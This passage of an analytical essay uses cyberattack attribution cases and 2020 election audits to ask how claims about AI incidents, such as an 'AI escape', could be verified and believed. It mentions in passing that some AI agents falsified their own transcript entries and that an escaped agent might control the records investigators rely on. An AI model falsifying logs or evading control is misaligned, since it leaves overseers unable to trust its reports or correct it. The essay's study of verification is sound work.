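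This showed that somebody wanted to frame North Korea, but it didn't show who. Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security company FireEye, looked at infected Word documents that the hackers had sent to Olympic targets. He traced the servers behind the documents to a domain name that hackers had used against US state election offices in 2016. US prosecutors attributed those attacks to Russian military intelligence, and in 2020 they charged six of its officers over Olympic Destroyer, NotPetya and other attacks.

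The false header misled people who thought a single match was enough to identify the attacker. A history of servers, documents and past targets is harder to fake because every piece has to fit the others. Researchers could discover the deception because many of them had copies of the malware. If only one agency had held the file, it could have accurately reported that the header matched a North Korean program, but anyone who concluded from this that North Korea was responsible would have been wrong.

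### Whom people believe

*Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2022) reports two survey experiments in the United States on how the public judges attribution claims. The experiments compared how cues from politicians, intelligence agencies and independent experts affected people's confidence in a claim and their support for retaliation.

In the first experiment, Democrats and Republicans responded similarly when independent observers endorsed a claim. But when the question linked the claim to retaliation, Democrats seemed to choose their answers to avoid endorsing a proposal from Trump, then president. In the second, supporters of both parties responded much more favourably to independent experts than to the intelligence agencies. Leal and Musgrave conclude that some of the apparent division over facts is partisan cheerleading, in which people give the answer that suits their side.

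When officials announce an AI escape and ask for new powers at the same time, some people may reject the claim because they oppose the powers. It would be better to have independent experts assess the event first and to debate the response separately. Researchers can simply tell survey respondents that experts are independent, but in the Sony dispute, several people outside the government claimed expertise and disagreed with each other, so the public also had to decide which experts to trust.

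Jardine, Porter and Shandler tested how certain a government needs to appear. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), they asked 2,025 Americans to choose between invented scenarios that differed in the suspect, the certainty of the attribution and the proposed response. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*, intelligence sources are 70% certain that China attacked the United States in one scenario and 40% certain that Britain did in the other.

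Support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker fell, and the estimated threshold for public support was about 60% certainty. The threshold also depended on the suspect. At 50% certainty, people were more willing to retaliate against China than against Britain, and whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

The participants saw only a percentage, without the evidence behind it. An agency might therefore win support by stating a higher number, which outsiders could check only against its past record. If it had called 20 claims "70% certain", about 14 of them should have turned out to be true. No such record exists for AI escapes. Jardine and colleagues did not ask about AI suspects, but people who already fear AI might well accept weaker evidence against it, as the participants did against China.

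The timing of an attribution probably matters too. *Responding to uncertainty*, which also uses a survey experiment, argues that the certainty and timing of an attribution affect support for retaliation more than whether the attack was digital or physical. The political scientist Marcus Schulzke, whose work Egloff discusses, argues that people dislike ambiguity about a threat and often choose an explanation before investigators have finished. Investigators who publish a careful account months later then have to persuade people who have already made up their minds.

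### How much an accuser should publish

Eichensehr proposes that international law require a state that publicly blames another for a cyberattack to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. Outsiders could repeat the analysis with the published material or combine that material with their own evidence. The evidence would have to show that the accusation was more likely true than false. Eichensehr's model is a report on a Chinese military hacking unit in which the security company Mandiant explained its reasoning and included technical data that other investigators could use.

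The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands say international law does not require them to reveal the evidence behind their attributions. They have not explained their position in detail, but protecting intelligence sources is an obvious reason. Eichensehr replies that private companies often publish detailed attributions without using secret sources, and that governments can draw on this work. A government that can't disclose enough could still defend itself and say nothing in public.

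The reply is convincing about identifying the machine and often about identifying the person. It is less convincing about identifying the responsible party, since a security company rarely has access to a foreign government's orders. A strict rule on evidence would sometimes prevent a government from making a correct accusation. It would also be harder on countries with weak cyber capabilities, which may be unable to gather the evidence.

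Eichensehr accepts that there might be fewer accusations, because false ones can do lasting damage. If a state falsely blames another for a power cut and publishes no evidence, the accused cannot refute the details, and the accuser can later cite the incident to justify attacking power grids itself. Allies may not provide much of a check. When several countries blamed Russia for cyberattacks on Georgia in 2020, the Czech foreign ministry supported them while saying it did not have the primary forensic evidence.

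Some legal authorities suggest that more serious accusations require stronger evidence. This standard seems right for an AI emergency, where the proposed measures might include taking over a company. But a government facing a severe attack may have the least time to collect such evidence, so it may need temporary powers that expire unless it produces more evidence.

In 2016, the Swiss government published a detailed technical report on a break-in at RUAG, a state-owned defence company, without naming a culprit. After an AI incident, a government could similarly publish the evidence that a break-in occurred while leaving open whether anyone had instructed the agent.

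### Independent bodies and universities

Other proposals would assign attribution to an organisation that people trust more than any single government. They differ mainly over who should belong to it. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, suggested a council of states that would hear both sides and could award damages. Microsoft proposed an organisation of governments, companies and academics, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In a study that Microsoft sponsored, RAND recommended leaving governments out because they might withhold evidence or steer investigations away from their own operations.

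Governments could politicise the organisation's findings, but without them it might lack the intelligence to identify who gave the orders. China has often said that attribution is nearly impossible, so it might refuse to take part, and much of the world would then doubt the results. Eichensehr therefore proposes adding a new body alongside the existing investigators instead of replacing them. In the Democratic National Committee case, a single body that waited for every member to agree might not have reported before the election.

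Egloff wants universities to do more attribution work, because they are used to publishing their methods and do not depend on selling security services. Teams in several countries could compensate for each other's national bias. However, companies and governments own most of the data, and academics who contradict powerful accusers or suspects may face personal risks. After an AI incident, researchers might also need access to a secret model to test an explanation.

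### China and the United States, 2025

In 2025, the United States and China accused each other of major cyberattacks without showing outsiders the most important evidence. In August, agencies from the United States and 12 other countries published a technical warning about Chinese hackers in telecommunications networks. They listed IP addresses and methods that network owners could look for, and named three Chinese companies that they said supplied China's military and intelligence services. They did not publish the evidence for that connection, and China rejected the accusation.

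On October 19, China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. The ministry said it had irrefutable evidence that the operation began in 2022 with staff members' phones and later used 42 specialised tools. According to a Chinese technical report, one tool closely resembled a known NSA program, but that program was leaked publicly in 2017, so other hackers could have copied it. The ministry also said many of the attacks took place at night in Beijing, which fits American working hours, but other attackers could easily choose the same hours. The US embassy did not directly address the accusation and called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks.

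Both accusations may be true. Each side has made public more evidence about the methods and machines than about who gave the orders, so which government readers believe will depend largely on their view of the two. Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022) had already warned that the two countries' different understandings of public attribution were harming relations between them. An American claim that an AI model had escaped to China would meet the same distrust.

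### Applying this to AI incidents

The three questions also apply to AI incidents, except that investigators may be looking for a model rather than a person.

| Question | Cyberattack | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine? | Addresses and servers in the victim's logs | The same, plus the developer's or cloud provider's records |
| Which person or model? | Working hours, reused accounts, mistakes | Transcripts and account records |
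| Which responsible party? | Orders, payments, secret intelligence | Prompts, approvals and staff messages |

The developer holds most of the evidence in the last column. Malware ends up on its victims' machines, so researchers in many countries could examine NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. An agent's transcript normally stays with the company that runs the agent, so Hugging Face could not see the instructions behind the July 2026 attack. A cross-checking rule for AI incidents would therefore have to cover the company running the agent as well as the government.

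A suspected AI agent may also be running on the machines that record its actions. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their transcripts, whereas foreign hackers seldom control the investigators' files. Behavioural clues are less useful too, because an agent has no regular working hours and a recognisable style points to the model rather than to whoever deployed it. A human hacker could use a well-known model to make an attack look autonomous. Investigators should check whether the clues are consistent with each other, as Kaspersky did with the false header.

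When officials announce an escape, they could commit to their secret evidence by publishing a Merkle root of it. A court or inquiry could later check the traffic records against the root while an informant's report stayed secret. If the FBI had done this in December 2014, readers of the 2018 complaint could have learned how much of the complaint's evidence the government already had when it blamed North Korea.

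Officials could still abuse the method by preparing several conflicting files, publishing a root for each and later opening only the one that suited them. They should publish a single root for each accusation, with a statement of what they believe happened and how certain they are. The law could also set a date by which a court must see the evidence, so that officials could not keep the file closed if their evidence turned out to be weak.

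## Election records and belief: the 2020 US vote

Most people could not see the evidence in the disputes over cyberattacks, but strong evidence about the 2020 US presidential election was open to inspection. Officials in Georgia recounted about five million paper ballots by hand while party observers watched. In Arizona, Republicans who doubted the result commissioned their own count. Both counts put Joe Biden ahead of Donald Trump, yet in 2026 at least half of Republicans still told pollsters that someone had stolen or rigged the election.

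### Why paper is strong evidence

Computers count well, but *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) points out that they are poor at producing evidence that they counted correctly. To address this weakness, the researchers Rivest and Wack proposed a test for voting systems called software independence. A system passes if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

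Paper ballots let people check a machine's count. Voters can read their ballots before handing them in. A machine that later miscounts a ballot cannot rewrite it, and people who distrust the machine can count the same ballots by hand. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) compares such a system to a tamper-evident one, because a serious software fault leaves a trace. But the paper trail is convincing only if it is complete and intact. *PROVIDENCE* (2022), a paper on election audits, therefore calls for checking how officials stored the ballots as well as checking the count.

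Voters do not always check their printed ballots. Georgia's polling places had touchscreen machines that printed each voter's choices in plain text and in a scanner code that people cannot read. The Carter Center's *The Georgia Risk-Limiting Audit/Hand Tally* (2021) cites an experiment in which only 40% of voters looked at such a printout and only 6% caught errors the researchers had introduced. In a Georgia survey, 90% said they had reviewed theirs. A hand count of the text would expose a mismatch between the text and the code, but not a wrong choice that appeared in both and that the voter had missed.

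### Risk-limiting audits

A risk-limiting audit checks the reported winner by hand-counting a random sample of ballots. Officials set a risk limit, the largest chance they will accept that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome. They then draw ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, and if it never is, they count every ballot. Close contests need larger samples. In the kind of audit Georgia planned, halving the margin roughly quadruples the sample. With a 10% risk limit, one of the state's Senate contests would have needed about 1,900 ballots, and the presidential contest about 1.5 million. To choose the sample, 20 people typically each roll a ten-sided die, and the resulting number determines which ballots the software picks. Anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that nobody hand-picked the sample.

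An audit requires much less hand counting when the margin is wider. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024) reports that the next presidential audit covered only 442 batches of ballots, even with a stricter risk limit of 5%. The hand count matched the original totals exactly in 381 batches.

### Georgia's three counts

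In 2020, Georgia's secretary of state, the Republican Brad Raffensperger, ordered a full hand count because finding 1.5 million particular ballots would have been harder than counting all of them. Teams in all 159 counties went through 41,881 batches of ballots, according to VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020). The Carter Center, a nonpartisan organisation that observes elections worldwide, sent 52 monitors to 25 counties. In every county they visited, they found monitors from at least one of the two main parties, and Republicans were often more numerous. Some Republican monitors seemed hostile to the counters, and party monitors often did not appear to understand the audit.

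Trump's campaign then requested a recount by machine, which gave Georgia three results:

| Count | Method | Biden's lead |
|---|---|---|
| First certified result, November 20 | Scanners | 12,670 |
| Audit, November 13–18 | By hand | 12,284 |
| Recount, November 24 to December 3 | Scanners again | 11,779 |

When the hand count ended, Georgia was reporting a lead of 12,780 votes for Biden, according to the Miami Herald. The lead in the hand count differed from that by 496 votes, or about 0.01% of the total. The total number of votes differed by about 0.1%, less than the 1.0–1.5% that earlier research had suggested ordinary human error could cause. The machine recount found 766 fewer votes than the first certified result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After third count, Georgia again certifies Biden’s election win* (2020).

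Counting mistakes change the winner only if they mostly favour one side, so a 1% error rate can leave the result intact even when the margin is 0.25%. Here, two different methods produced almost the same lead, which suggests that the mistakes did not mostly favour one side.

The hand count also exposed mistakes. Four counties found a few thousand votes they had not counted, as Michigan Public (2020) reported. Some counties had failed to upload all their memory cards, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Historic First Statewide Audit of Paper Ballots Upholds Result of Presidential Race* (2020). The corrections cut Biden's lead by more than 1,000 votes, so officials rigging the audit for him would have had little reason to find the missing votes.

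This kind of audit does not show whether everyone who voted was eligible. The secret ballot makes eligibility harder to check afterwards, because nobody should be able to link a counted ballot to a voter. A sceptic could therefore accept all three counts and still allege that ineligible people had voted.

### The doubters' own count

Republicans in Arizona's state senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a Florida company, to review the ballots of Maricopa County, the state's largest. Cyber Ninjas (2021) reported 2,088,569 ballots in the presidential contest, 994 fewer than the official count. In its count, Biden had 1,040,873 votes, 99 more than in the official count, and Trump had 995,404, 261 fewer. Biden's lead in the county grew by 360 votes, to 45,469.

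The company's chief executive, Doug Logan, called these "very small discrepancies", according to Bradner and Rappard of CNN. But the reviewers told the senators that the tally left other questions about the election open, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Trump's political action committee had already presented a leaked draft as proof of fraud, according to Law & Crime.

The company's count was poor evidence. According to Election Law Blog, three election experts went through the company's records, concluded that nobody could validate or replicate its numbers, and thought the results were made up. The official count does not depend on the review, so this is no reason to doubt Biden's win. In the review, people whose sponsors had hoped for the opposite result admitted that he had won. One might have expected someone who distrusted the county's officials to give that admission some weight.

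Polls show no sign that the Arizona report changed many Republican voters' minds about Biden's win. Greenberg (2022), in *Most Republicans still falsely believe Trump’s stolen election claims*, found that about a quarter of them called the win legitimate in spring 2021, before the report, and about the same share did in June 2022.

### What the polls asked

Two polls from 2026 appear to show less disbelief. Reuters (2026) and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 4,557 adults in April, and YouGov (2026) ran a poll with The Economist in June.

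| Poll | View of the 2020 election | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Several pollsters, to June 2022 | Biden was not the legitimate winner | About 70%; 61% in one poll |
| Reuters/Ipsos, April 2026 | It was stolen from Trump | 63% |
| Economist/YouGov, June 2026 | It was "rigged" | 50% |

The polls behind the drop from 70% to 50% asked different questions, so the drop is not a reliable trend. A person could consider Biden's win illegitimate because of late changes to voting rules or slanted news coverage without believing that anyone falsified votes. "Stolen" more clearly implies a crime, while "rigged" can mean almost any unfair advantage. Pollsters may also differ in how they offer a "not sure" option and whom they count as Republican. Reuters reports that the share who call the election stolen has hardly changed in recent years.

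Republicans also disagree with each other. In the YouGov poll, 66% of those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement called the election rigged, compared with 32% of other Republicans. Distrust often concerns other people's votes. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Republicans were generally confident that their own ballots would be counted.

Interviews help explain why recounts changed so little. Researchers at the University of Texas spoke to 56 people who thought Trump had probably won and found that they held several theories at once. One researcher told Greenberg that if someone has five reasons for the belief, refuting one still leaves four. A hand count can check whether machines switched votes, but not whether ineligible people voted. One woman in a focus group said that the vehemence of the denials had helped convince her the election was fixed. When denials strengthen a claim, it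 is as hard to refute as a claim about an AI that erases all its traces.

People's confidence in a count also depends on whether their candidate won. Trump's supporters and opponents could see the same official records of the 2020 vote, but surveys by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, found that after the election, confidence in the national count fell from 56% to 28% among his supporters and rose from 61% to 88% among his opponents.

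### Experiments on changing minds

Because polls cannot show how a particular message or audit affects people's beliefs, researchers randomly assign people to receive different information and then compare their answers.

Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, showed real tweets to 4,283 Americans after the 2018 midterm elections. The groups saw one of the following:

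- tweets unrelated to politics;
- four tweets in which Republican politicians alleged fraud;
- eight such tweets;
- four such tweets and four corrections from news organisations.

The researchers measured confidence in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Seeing four fraud tweets lowered confidence by 0.15, and seeing eight lowered it by 0.17. Among Republicans, eight lowered it by 0.27. People who also saw the corrections were still 0.09 less confident than the group that saw no political tweets. The corrections may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and there was almost no improvement among Republicans.

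A well-run audit might affect people's beliefs about an election more than corrections do. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) showed 2,000 Americans several pairs of imaginary counties and asked which county in each pair had the more reliable result. The counties differed in who had audited the election, how many ballots the auditors had checked, how many errors they had found and whether they had published the findings. Publication mattered most, but people also preferred larger audits and, on average, audits by outside contractors. Whether the auditors found 0, 10 or 100 errors made no consistent difference.

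People may still take account of what an audit finds, since the discrepancies were small and the researchers did not test an audit that overturned a result. In a separate experiment, mentioning only that an audit had confirmed the winner had no measurable effect on confidence. Adding that the totals had differed by 0.02% or 1% slightly raised confidence that the right candidate had won. Auditors may therefore be able to disclose small errors without reducing confidence in the result.

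Who delivers the message can matter too. In *Prebunking and Credible Source Corrections Increase Election Credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues tested two approaches on 3,772 Americans shortly before the 2022 midterms. Some participants read about Republican leaders, judges and governors who had accepted Biden's win. Others read about false claims they might hear and the safeguards that protect elections, an approach called prebunking. A third group read about topics such as hiking.

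In the third group, 32.5% of Republicans said that Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner. The figure was 43.8% among those who had read about Republican officials and 38.5% among those who had read about the safeguards. By December, the effects of the Republican testimony were no longer measurable. The explanation of the safeguards had longer-lasting effects on some questions.

Another experiment in the same series found that prebunking worked only when the researchers left out the warning about misleading claims. They concluded that the effect came from the new information about procedures. In Brazil, too, explaining the safeguards raised confidence, although its voting machines produce no paper record that voters can check. Explaining safeguards can therefore build trust even in systems with weaker evidence, so greater public confidence is not evidence that the records are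 sound.

Correcting a single claim has a narrower effect. *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, by Carey, Chun and colleagues, describes a December 2022 experiment in which about half of 2,896 participants received a fact-check on that year's election for governor of Arizona. The fact-check refuted the claim that problems at polling places in Maricopa County had affected only conservative areas. It reduced belief in the claim by 0.27 points on a four-point scale, but by January the effect had shrunk to 0.11 points. It had no measurable effect on confidence in the 2022 or 2020 elections as a whole, or on beliefs about how common fraud was.

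The largest gains came from a much longer lesson, which Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues tested in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*. They recruited 871 conservative Republicans in the last four days before the 2024 election. Half studied about 24 short modules on election security, with quizzes and an AI tutor, while the other half studied the branches of government in the same way. The election modules refuted false claims by both parties, including the Democratic claim that Trump's campaign had worked with Russian officials to alter vote totals in 2016. Participants earned bonuses for learning the facts, but not for changing their views.

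On a 100-point scale, the election modules raised confidence in the 2020 result by about 11 points, and by 15 among people who started out sceptical. About a third of the gain remained two weeks later. That estimate is cautious because the researchers assumed that anyone who did not return had gone back to their original view. Trump had also won in the meantime, which may have raised confidence in both groups. Even so, two weeks is a short follow-up for describing an effect with the word "durably".

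### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what participants received. Four tweets take a minute to read, while 24 modules with paid quizzes require sustained attention. Berlinski and colleagues used corrections from mainstream news organisations, which many Republicans distrust, whereas the more successful messages in 2022 quoted Republicans who had nothing to gain by defending Biden's win.

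The studies also measured different beliefs, and it is easier to change someone's mind about printers in one county than about whether American elections are honest. The long training covered many claims, which left sceptics with fewer alternative theories. A survey taken within five minutes of the message will also usually find a larger effect than one taken a month later.

Even the best result probably overstates what a public campaign could achieve. Stagnaro and colleagues excluded people unwilling to take part in a long study, and they acknowledge their volunteers may have been unusually open to new information. Most people will not study election security for an hour, and those who do could hear the fraud claims again soon afterward.

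### Who had to be convinced

Biden took office without most Republicans accepting his win, because the decisions belonged to a much smaller group of people. Some of them relied directly on the recounts:

| Audience | What it did | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | None of the judges in more than 60 lawsuits found fraud that changed the outcome | Evidence that met legal standards |
| Certifying officials | Georgia certified Biden's win twice | A completed count and a legal duty |
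| Journalists | The Associated Press waited for the hand count before declaring Biden the winner in Georgia | A result that a recount was unlikely to change |
| Wider public | Remained divided | No common standard or deadline |

Judges weighed the records in fewer cases than the number of lawsuits suggests, because they dismissed some on procedural grounds. But people who alleged fraud in court had to name an error and give evidence for it. On December 7, a federal judge dismissed a prominent suit by the former Trump lawyer Sidney Powell. Georgia recertified its result the same day (Georgia Secretary of State, *Secretary of State Certifies Election, Kraken Case Dismissed*, 2020).

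Certifying officials did not have to be personally convinced either. Georgia's Republican governor, Brian Kemp, certified the state's electors without clearly endorsing the result, saying that the law required him to, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). The Associated Press also followed a rule against declaring a winner while a recount is likely, and it called the state once the hand count had in effect served as a recount, according to a report that CJME carried.

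These institutions had their own rules and deadlines, so they could act on records that millions of people still rejected. But that disbelief had consequences. On January 6, 2021, Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the election. Jaffe and colleagues cite a count in which more than half of the Republican candidates in the 2022 midterms had raised doubts about the 2020 result. Voters elected Trump again in 2024, and he controlled the executive branch when the FBI seized Fulton County's ballots in January 2026. The recounts helped determine who became president in 2021, but they could not prevent the dispute from returning under a government that rejected their results.

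### How far AI incidents are comparable

People would be harder to persuade with an AI company's log than with ballots. Two people can look at a mark on a ballot and agree which candidate it favours. Most people would have to trust someone else's mathematics to accept an inclusion proof, and even with a genuine transcript, they may need an expert to explain whether a command was dangerous.

A log also depends more on software than a paper ballot does. Voters can inspect their ballots before the machine counts them, but a program usually creates the log entry, and no person checks it at the time. The entry may be false from the start, as some of OpenAI's agents showed. Records from a victim or an internet provider are more like a hand count, because they do not depend on the company's software.

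Far fewer people can check an AI company's logs than can check an election count. Georgia recruited election workers and other available staff to count its ballots, and both parties could send observers. An AI company's transcripts are too sensitive to publish, so only a small group is likely to see them. No rival party has an automatic right to observe the inspection, and the law does not yet provide for anything like a recount or a certified result.

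The choice of reviewers would affect how the public reacts. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a survey of 1,036 American adults, 49% said they would be very or extremely likely to consider information factual if scientists had verified it. The figure was 19% for federal agencies, 13% for businesses and 9% for an AI system. The low figure for AI is a particular difficulty for inquiries that rely on an AI model for most of the reading, as the one into the Hugging Face attack did.

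Trump had spent months warning about mail-in ballots before anyone voted in 2020, so many people had an explanation ready before they saw any evidence. The public has no such settled view on whether a particular AI model escaped from a particular company, so a clear early account could have more influence than a late correction of a belief people already hold.

That advantage might not last long. Jaffe and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed about audits, but Republicans preferred outside contractors and Democrats trusted them less. They attribute this split to the partisan reviews in Arizona and Wisconsin. Trust in the accuser can also change with the party in power. In AP-NORC's surveys, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in federal agencies for information about the government rose from 26% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Democrats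 fell from 72% to 41%. If federal officials announced an AI escape, people might quickly divide along party lines.

Hashes are also easier to compare than hand counts, because the same data always produces the same hash. Every hand count of five million ballots will differ slightly, so election officials have to explain why small discrepancies are harmless. Investigators can also often trace a log entry to an account or a machine and look for a matching record elsewhere. Because ballots are secret, officials can't ask the voter who cast a counted ballot whether it is correct.

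Based on the experiments, companies and regulators could explain how the logs work before any incident and publish as much of each review as security allows. Reviewers should include people who would have preferred a different finding, such as a prominent critic of the company if the records support its denial, or a member of the governing party if the records contradict the government. Judging by the evidence from 2022, their testimony would persuade some people at first, but the effect could fade within weeks.
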